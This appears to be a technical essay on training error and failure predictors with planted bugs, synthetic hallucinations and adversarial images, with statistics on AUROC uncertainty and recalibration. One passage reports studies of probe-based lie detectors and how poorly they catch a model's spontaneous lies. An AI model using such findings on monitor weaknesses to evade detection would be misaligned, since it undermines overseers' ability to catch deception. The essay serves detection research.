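**CriticGPT.** McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write comments on mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It produces a written critique instead of a failure score, but it faces the same shortage of labelled errors. They collected most of its training data as follows:

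1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts (a rule that was not strictly enforced).
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trains to write critiques that this model scores highly.

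The main reason for inserting bugs was to make critiques easier to judge. When a program is unaltered, a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim in a critique is true, or may overlook a serious bug that the critique doesn't mention. When the bug is already known, the rater only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed with each other more often on programs with known bugs. Many of ChatGPT's answers also had no serious bug, so they were of little use for training a critic.

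CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did in their own code reviews, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a person had already noticed.

The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, since someone had already found each of them. That alone could have narrowed CriticGPT's lead, so the two figures don't cleanly measure what was lost in moving to natural bugs. But McAleese and colleagues also found that the training data had a direct effect. Before they added a search procedure that produces longer critiques, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, this version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, which had also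 been trained much more.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics trained with inserted bugs, according to automatic grading by GPT-4. This is probably because the raters' judgments were too unreliable without a known bug. CriticGPT was also better at finding natural bugs and avoiding false claims about them than a version of ChatGPT with a more comparable amount of training.

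An early version of the critic did not significantly help people choose between a working and a failing solution to difficult competition problems. ChatGPT had produced these solutions over many attempts, and the failing ones contained subtle, naturally occurring bugs.

### Probes and text the model did not write

Planted errors pose an extra difficulty for failure predictors that are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal features as input. To get features for a planted error, developers feed the altered text through the model as if the model had written it. The resulting features reflect how the model processes an error it didn't make, and they may differ from its features when it makes an error itself.

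Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Much of the recent evidence concerns lies. Lies differ from mistakes, but lie detection has a similar shortage of examples, so researchers often instruct a model to lie or put false statements into its answers.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares both distinctions at once. The study fitted one detector to a model's own responses and another to a fixed dataset, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On lies the model told under instruction, AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On lies it told without any instruction, the results were:

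| | Trained on the model's own responses | Trained on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the model's own text helped, especially with the larger model, but this gain was much smaller than the gap between instructed and spontaneous lies. At the threshold used, the detector caught 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. These lies were also subtle, so part of the gap may arise because they were harder to detect.

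The direction of transfer also seems to matter. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were nearly perfect on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception, and those meant to identify the type of deception did no better than chance. One explanation is that an instruction to lie adds a strong signal of its own, and a probe that learned without that signal still works when it is present. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes and likewise treats its results mainly as a comparison of training data, because the mix of examples affects how well a probe can separate lying from things that merely accompany it.

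The evidence is more mixed for factual mistakes. *HACK* (2025) examines cases in which a model gives a wrong answer although it has learned the right one. A probe trained on generic examples was worse at finding a model's errors than one trained on examples specific to that model. But *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on another model's text. A probe for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's text or on text from a much smaller Llama model.

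These findings are consistent if how an error arose matters more than which model made it. The Llama model's hallucinations were off-policy for Mistral, but they were natural errors that a language model made while answering. I don't know of an experiment here that varies these two factors separately on the same task, so this is only the most plausible reading.

### Why planted errors mislead

Planted errors are local because a rule usually changes one word and leaves the rest of the text as it was. If "two clinics" becomes "seven clinics" and the next sentence still says "both will open in May", the checker can find the contradiction without consulting the article. By contrast, when a model makes a natural error early on, it tends to write the rest of the text to match.

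*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) shows that planted errors can be much easier to detect than real ones. Models had to mark the false words in long descriptions of images. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The comparison doesn't involve training on planted errors, so the difference must come from the errors themselves.

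Planted errors leave traces of editing. In one of FactCC's published examples, a name swap produces a football coach called Bordeaux. A checker can flag that sentence without reading the article, so it may learn to spot such oddities instead of comparing the sentence with the article.

Language models write smoother errors than rules do, but they also leave traces. In HaluEval, a widely used dataset, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the text alone, which scored 0.98 on HaluEval's question-answering set and 0.71 on MedHallu, a medical dataset. A probe that reads a model's internal features and scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore have detected only how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer.

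Developers can reduce the problem by editing the correct examples too, as FactCC does with its paraphrases. They can also train a classifier to tell altered outputs from unaltered ones, as McAleese and colleagues did with the inserted bugs. This was difficult for small models, which suggests the edits left no obvious traces, though larger models did better. Natural data needs similar care, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every hallucination detector with a naive classifier that uses surface features of the training set.

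**Planted errors follow their author's idea of a mistake.** *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models to write faulty programs like those students hand in. Human judges took 84% of them for real students' work and rated them more plausible than real students' programs, with average scores of 4.27 and 3.78. But 46% of the planted bugs were wrong conditions and another 22% were boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step too soon. Real students' programs went wrong in messier ways. Asking people whether planted errors look realistic is therefore a weak check, because people may expect the same textbook mistakes that the model produces.

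The mismatch also appeared in reverse in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), where detectors trained on real bugs did worse on planted bugs than those trained on planted bugs.

### When the planted errors look exactly right

A natural response is to plant better errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) pursued this approach nearly to its limit in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where they tried to get small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

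For multiplication, they studied the mistakes models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote six rules to imitate them. They put one to four errors into 20% of the worked solutions, following each error with a fixed phrase acknowledging the mistake and then the correct step. The model was trained to produce the acknowledgment and the correction, but not the error.

They then checked how well the rules covered reality. For each of 100 natural errors per model, they generated 10,000 planted versions of the same step. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the natural errors turned up among them, digit for digit. The models still failed to recognize many natural errors:

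| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

How often each error was planted may be part of the reason. The rules often gave a high probability to the exact error Qwen2.5 had made in multiplication, but did so less often for Gemma 3, whose recognition rate fell much further. It is easier to write rules that cover every error than rules that plant each error as often as it really occurs.

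But I think the larger problem is where the errors occur. The rules choose a step at random, so they mostly damage steps that the model would have got right. The model can then detect the error because the written number differs from the one it would have calculated. A natural error produces no such mismatch, since the wrong number is the model's own result. Consistent with this, models that flagged a natural mistake often wrote the same wrong step again.

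The same reasoning applies to any failure predictor that relies on the base model's features or probabilities. The base model didn't generate the planted errors and will often give them a low probability. The predictor can then learn to flag low-probability text, which the base model's probabilities already identify, and miss errors that the base model gives a high probability. A checker built from an unrelated model should be less vulnerable, provided it doesn't accept the same mistakes.

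### What planting does well

Even so, detectors trained on planted errors sometimes catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors to find false statements about a paper in its peer reviews, using only errors that a language model had planted. Among 1,161 genuine reviews, people had found 20 with a real error of this kind, and the best detector flagged all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 250 reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. It is still useful for screening, because someone looking for errors could skip more than three quarters of the reviews. The catch rate is uncertain with only 20 cases, since a detector that catches 86% of such errors on average would still flag all 20 about 5% of the time.

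The detectors also did almost as well when other language models had planted the test errors, so they had not just learned one model's style. In images, training on planted errors also transfers partly to real errors. In *HalluGen* (2025), a detector trained on false details planted in restored images had an AUC of 0.91 on one type of planted detail, 0.77 on another, and 0.73 on false details that had not been planted.

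Exact labels are probably the most valuable advantage of planting errors. The developers know which word or line is wrong, so they can train a predictor to point to it, and they have the correct version for comparison. With natural errors, someone has to find the mistake first, and McAleese and colleagues' experience suggests that people are often bad at this.

The supply of planted errors is also practically unlimited. *FormalRx* (2026) is about translating mathematical statements into a language that a computer can check. A language model planted errors of specified types in 17,000 correct translations, producing 70,000 faulty ones. A compiler rejected about 14,000 of these as invalid code. After a second language model checked that the rest contained the intended error, 52,521 remained, about three for every correct translation. The filtering matters because language models don't plant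 errors reliably. In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that the models' output often pointed out the planted mistake or contained an implausible one.

Finally, planting can cover errors too rare to collect, such as an answer that reverses the meaning of a medical instruction. Fifty edits give 50 examples, however rarely the model makes the mistake itself. The planted errors may not look much like the model's own, but training a predictor on imperfect examples of a dangerous error is probably better than training it on none.

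If some natural errors are available, He and colleagues' results support training on planted errors first and natural ones last. As they added real bugs to the second phase, precision rose, but recall fell at first and began to recover only once they used between a sixth and a third of the real data, which is roughly 100 to 200 real bugs in the case of wrong variables.

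## Testing which mistakes the predictor anticipates

Every way of collecting errors favours some kinds of mistake over others, so an overall test score can hide what a failure predictor misses. He and colleagues' bug detector was almost perfect on new planted bugs and far worse on real ones, and a predictor trained on blurred inputs can score well just by recognizing blur. To find such gaps, developers need to test each kind of error separately:

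1. Before altering or reweighting anything, set aside a random sample of labelled inputs like those the base model will receive in use. Record which ones it gets wrong, and keep these natural errors for the final test.
2. Build a separate test set for each other source of errors, such as corrupted inputs, attacked inputs or planted mistakes. Include the altered inputs that the base model gets right. Keep all copies of an original together, either in training or in testing.
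3. Train one predictor on each source, with the same architecture and, if possible, the same number of errors.
4. Test every predictor on every test set. Enter the AUROCs in a table with training sources in rows and test sources in columns, and note the number of errors in each column.
5. Add a row for the maximum class probability, and compare every cell with the figure for that baseline in the same column.
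6. Train another predictor on all the sources except one, and test it on the missing one.

Comparisons are safest within a column, because every score there comes from the same test cases. Differences along a row partly reflect how hard each test set is. The column of natural errors usually matters most. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.95 on errors from its training source but 0.60 on natural errors has probably learned a shortcut. One that scores 0.75 on both is likely to be more useful.

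Developers can also check whether the predictor finds errors that the base model makes with high confidence. They can pair each of these errors with a correct case that has nearly the same maximum class probability, and count how often the predictor gives the error the higher failure score. Ranking by maximum class probability alone would get about half of these pairs right, so a clearly higher figure means that the predictor adds information.

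### An experiment with nine kinds of image

In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) filled in a table like this for image classifiers. Their base models were a ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT). The failure predictors, which they call mentors, used the same two architectures and received only the image. Each mentor learned to imitate the base model's class probabilities and to predict its errors, with more emphasis on the errors as training went on.

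Han and Zhang used the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the validation set of ImageNet, which the base models had not trained on. They prepared nine versions of each set: one clean, four with mild corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), and four produced by different adversarial attacks. They used 70% of the original images for training and 30% for testing, and kept altered copies in the same split as their originals. They trained each predictor on one version and measured its balanced accuracy on all nine.

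Predictors trained on attacked images had the best average on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most useful attack gave an average of 74.3% when it changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full range. With changes eight times as large, the average fell to about 50%.

Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly altered images lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, so the predictor can learn from them where that boundary is. The drop may also have a simpler cause, which is that a strong attack can make the base model get nearly every image wrong, leaving the predictor almost no correct cases to learn from.

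They also tried mixed training sets. Adding clean and noisy images to the attacked ones raised the average on CIFAR-10 from 74.3% to 77.5%, and using all nine versions raised it to 78.4%. They consider these gains marginal because the first mixture needed 21,000 training images instead of 7,000. But those images were versions of the same 7,000 originals, so they needed no new labels. The larger sets mostly required more computing time, which seems worthwhile for a gain of three or four points.

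### The clean-image column

The final system, SuperMentor, is a ViT trained on images with the smallest attack. Han and Zhang tested it on ImageNet with several strengths of each corruption and attack, using the ResNet as the base model. It averaged 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for maximum class probability, 66.7% for a predictor trained with Luo and colleagues' steep slope loss, and 59.3% for ConfidNet.

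On clean images, SuperMentor instead did worse than maximum class probability, scoring 73.3% against 77.5% to 78.7% at the baseline's better thresholds. The baseline, which needs no extra training, would therefore have been the better choice for a classifier that receives mostly ordinary photographs. This is not too surprising, because SuperMentor never received the base model's output, and small attacks mainly reveal the small-margin errors that the baseline already tends to flag.

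The result was different on a second dataset, microscope images of bowel tissue. The table shows balanced accuracy on these images, again with a ResNet as the base model.

| Test images | Maximum class probability, threshold 0.5 | Maximum class probability, threshold 0.9 | ConfidNet | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.0% | 72.5% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Speckle noise | 59.1% | 78.5% | 61.3% | 64.1% |
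| Blur | 53.0% | 72.1% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Spatter | 53.2% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 84.1% |
| Altered saturation | 50.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| Attacks (average of four) | 53.8% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 88.4% |
| Average of all nine | 53.8% | 72.1% | 76.5% | 81.8% |

SuperMentor was best on clean images here, and it would still lead on average if the four attacks counted as a single test set. But on images with speckle noise, it scored 14 points below the maximum class probability, and on images with altered saturation, none of these methods was much better than guessing.

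The two baseline columns use the same scores with different thresholds, which changes the result on clean images by almost 20 points. Han and Zhang tried three thresholds, and the highest, 0.9, was the best on average, so an even higher one might have narrowed SuperMentor's lead. AUROC is the better measure for the table because it compares rankings and doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Number of errors or kind of error

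Han and Zhang conclude that the source of the errors matters more than the loss function or training method. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the sources also differed in how many errors they supplied.

The ResNet was wrong on 3.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so a predictor trained on 7,000 of them had only about 211 errors to learn from. If an attack succeeded on, say, 40% of the same images, the attack-trained predictor would have had 2,800. The mixed training sets don't show whether the number of errors or the kind of errors explains the difference, because they started from attacked images and so already contained plenty of errors. It would be fairer to compare a predictor trained on the 211 clean errors with one trained on 211 attacked errors, using the same number of correct cases for both.

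An earlier version of the paper, which divided the data differently, offers some indirect evidence. It reports the average over the nine test sets for each training source. The next table shows these averages for ViT predictors on ImageNet. Each heading names the base model whose errors the predictor was trained on, then the one whose errors it had to predict.

| Training images | ResNet, ResNet | ResNet, ViT | ViT, ViT | ViT, ResNet |
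|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.3% | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Corrupted (average of four) | 73.6% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Attacked (average of four) | 75.6% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 71.4% |

With the ResNet as the base model, training on attacks beat training on clean images by 2.3 points on ImageNet and by about 7 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the ResNet's error rates, 70% of the clean images would contain about 8,400 errors on ImageNet, 1,100 on CIFAR-100 and 211 on CIFAR-10. A shortage of clean errors could explain much of the difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the lead was about as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, despite roughly five times as many clean errors.

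The choice of test sets also favours the attacks, which make up four of the nine. An improvement of 5.2 points on those four sets and none on the other five would be enough to produce the 2.3-point lead on ImageNet.

The predictor's architecture mattered more than its training source. With the ResNet as the base model, ViT predictors averaged 74.4% on ImageNet across all training sources, 8.8 points above the 65.6% average for ResNet predictors. The best and worst training sources for ViT predictors were only 3.8 points apart. Much of SuperMentor's advantage over ConfidNet may therefore come from its larger network.

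The scores in the earlier version may be too high. On all three datasets, its final predictor did worst on the attack it had trained on. On ImageNet, it scored 72.3% on that attack, 78.9% on clean images and 83.0% on another attack. This may be because it had trained on altered copies of the images in the other test sets. The final version prevents this by splitting the data by original image.

### From one base model to another

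The same table shows how well a predictor trained on one base model's errors predicts another's. ViT predictors lost little when the base model changed. The average drop was between 0.7 and 2.7 points across the three datasets and both kinds of predictor. Han and Zhang infer that ResNet and ViT classifiers make similar errors when trained on the same data.

This result supports borrowing errors from a related model, but it suggests that the predictors mostly learned which images are hard for classifiers in general. A predictor that had learned one base model's particular weaknesses should have lost more performance. The predictor may therefore miss mistakes that only the deployed model makes.

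Training on attacks transferred less well to a new base model than training on clean images. Its lead over clean training fell from 2.3 points to 1.2 when the base model changed from the ResNet to the ViT, and its lead of 1.6 points disappeared when the change went from the ViT to the ResNet. An attack is built from the gradients of one network's loss, so some of the errors it causes are presumably specific to that network. Errors on clean images may be almost as useful for developers who plan to replace the base model regularly.

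### Leaving out one kind of error

The base model will eventually make kinds of mistake that are missing from every training source. The best available way to simulate this is to leave a known kind out of the predictor's training data and then test on it. Kadavath and colleagues did this with school mathematics. ObsNet was trained only on attacked image regions and then tested on images containing pasted animals.

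Removing a kind of error also makes the training set smaller, which could lower the score by itself, so the fair comparison is with a predictor trained on all the kinds but with the same total number of errors. Suppose this predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 on photographs taken at night, and the one trained without night photographs has 0.58. In that case, the predictor needs examples of a condition to predict errors under it, and will probably do badly on other conditions missing from the data. If the second figure were 0.78, we would have more reason to trust the predictor on new conditions.

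The omitted kind of mistake has to be different enough from the kinds used in training. Leaving out one adversarial attack while training on three similar ones is an easy test, so leaving out all the attacks together is more informative. For natural errors, developers can leave out a class, a hospital or a type of question.

Han and Zhang ran this kind of test on SuperMentor, which had been trained on a single attack. Its balanced accuracy was between 69.6% and 71.0% on ImageNet images in which the object had a new background, 62.2% on artistic renditions such as cartoons and graffiti, and 62.6% on sketches. These are all better than guessing, but there are no matching figures for maximum class probability, so we can't tell whether the predictor was worth using on such images.

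### How uncertain the scores are

Many cells in the table will depend on a small number of errors. Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived a formula for the standard error of AUROC, which is the typical size of the chance variation from one test sample to another. For an AUROC of *A*, measured on *m* errors and *n* correct cases, it is

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }

Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both outrank a random correct case, and Q₂ is the chance that a random error outranks two random correct cases. A common approximation is Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.85, this gives:

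| Errors | Correct cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.077 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.035 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.018 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 99,950 | 0.034 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

The last row shows that adding correct cases hardly helps once they greatly outnumber the errors, so even a test set of a hundred thousand cases can be small for this purpose if it contains few errors.

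Comparing a predictor with the maximum class probability is somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because both scores come from the same cases. If a test set happens to contain unusually hard errors, both AUROCs tend to fall together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to take this into account. The standard error of the difference is

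√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROCs. With 50 errors, a standard error of 0.035 for each score and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.031, compared with 0.049 if the scores were independent. Trained predictors often beat the baseline by only one to three points, and 50 errors are too few to detect that reliably. With 200 errors among 4,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.015, so a true improvement of three points would still have only about an even chance of standing out clearly.

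In Han and Zhang's experiment, the model made about 91 errors on the clean CIFAR-10 test images. If a predictor flagged 70% of them, its balanced accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, even ignoring any uncertainty from the images the model classified correctly. The paper's margins of error come from running each experiment three times, so they reflect variation between training runs but not the chance selection of test images.

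A table with nine training sources and nine test sources has 81 cells, and about four of them would differ from the baseline at the usual 5% significance level even if no predictor were better or worse than the baseline. It is safer to decide in advance which few comparisons matter, starting with the natural errors. When a column has only three or four errors, a count such as "two of three flagged" is less misleading than an AUROC.

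The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but neighbouring pixels and frames from the same video are not. For such data, developers can repeatedly sample whole images or videos at random, with repeats, and measure how much the AUROC varies between samples.

### Restoring the true error rate

The table compares rankings, but many uses need a probability of failure. Predictors that train on balanced batches, as Han and Zhang's did, give scores that are far too high for a base model that rarely fails. If errors and correct cases each look the same in training as they do in use, and only their proportions differ, the correction is simple. It works on the log-odds, which for a probability *p* are log(p / (1 − p)):

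corrected log-odds = log-odds of the score + log(π / (1 − π)) − log(τ / (1 − τ))

Here τ is the share of errors in training and π is the base model's error rate in use. The lecture notes *Sampling and Weighting* (2026) explain why a constant correction is enough. The predictor has learned how much more common an input's features are among errors than among correct cases, and that ratio doesn't depend on how many errors there are. Example code from the statistical software company SAS applies the same correction to a logistic regression fitted to data that oversamples rare cases.

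For a predictor trained on clean CIFAR-10 images in balanced batches, τ = 50% and π = 3.02%, so the last term is zero and the term with π is log(0.0302 / 0.9698) = −3.47. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which the correction lowers to −1.27, a probability of 22%. A score of 0.5 becomes 3%, and failure is as likely as success at a score of about 0.97. As with class weights, the ranking stays the same.

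The error rate has to come from natural data, and it is uncertain too. If the base model is wrong on 30 of 1,000 fresh cases, its true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 4.3%. The same score of 0.9 could then mean a failure probability from 16% to 29%.

The correction is exact only for an ideal predictor. In an example from R-bloggers' *The Shift and Balance Fallacies* (2020), reweighting a small logistic regression changed all its coefficients, including those that determine the ranking, so no constant could fully undo the change. Training at the natural error rate isn't a complete solution either, because ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events (King and Zeng, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, 2001). *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) adds that the number of events matters more than their share, so 200 events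 among 10,000 cases may be enough even though 20 among 1,000 are a problem.

The assumption behind the correction usually fails for synthetic errors. An attacked image that the base model gets wrong doesn't look like a natural error, and a planted bug may be much easier to recognize than a real one. A constant shift can make the average predicted probability match the true error rate, but the individual probabilities may still be badly wrong. Developers can check them by sorting natural cases into a few groups by predicted probability and comparing the predictions in each group with the share of cases the base model got wrong.

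### Choosing a threshold on natural data

If checking an answer costs 2 euros and an unnoticed error costs 40, checking is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 5%. For the CIFAR-10 predictor, a 5% probability of failure corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.63, so applying the 5% threshold to the uncorrected scores would send far too many correct answers for checking.

If the limit is instead the number of cases people can check, developers can set the threshold without labels. To hand over 5% of cases, they can run the predictor on a large sample of recent inputs and choose the score that 5% of them exceed. The inputs have to be natural, since a threshold chosen on blurred or attacked images would probably hand over a different share in use.

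A target for the share of errors caught requires labelled natural errors. If a threshold catches 40 of 50 errors, the estimated share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. These 50 errors should be different from those used to choose the threshold, or the estimate will tend to be too high. Probabl's *Handling prevalence shift in imbalanced classification problems* recommends adapting the evaluation as well as the model when rare cases make up a different share of the collected data than of the data in use. For example, a robot test with 30 failures and 30 successes can estimate the share of failures caught and the share of successes wrongly flagged. But to estimate the share of alarms that will be correct, the successes need much more weight, to match how often the robot succeeds in use.
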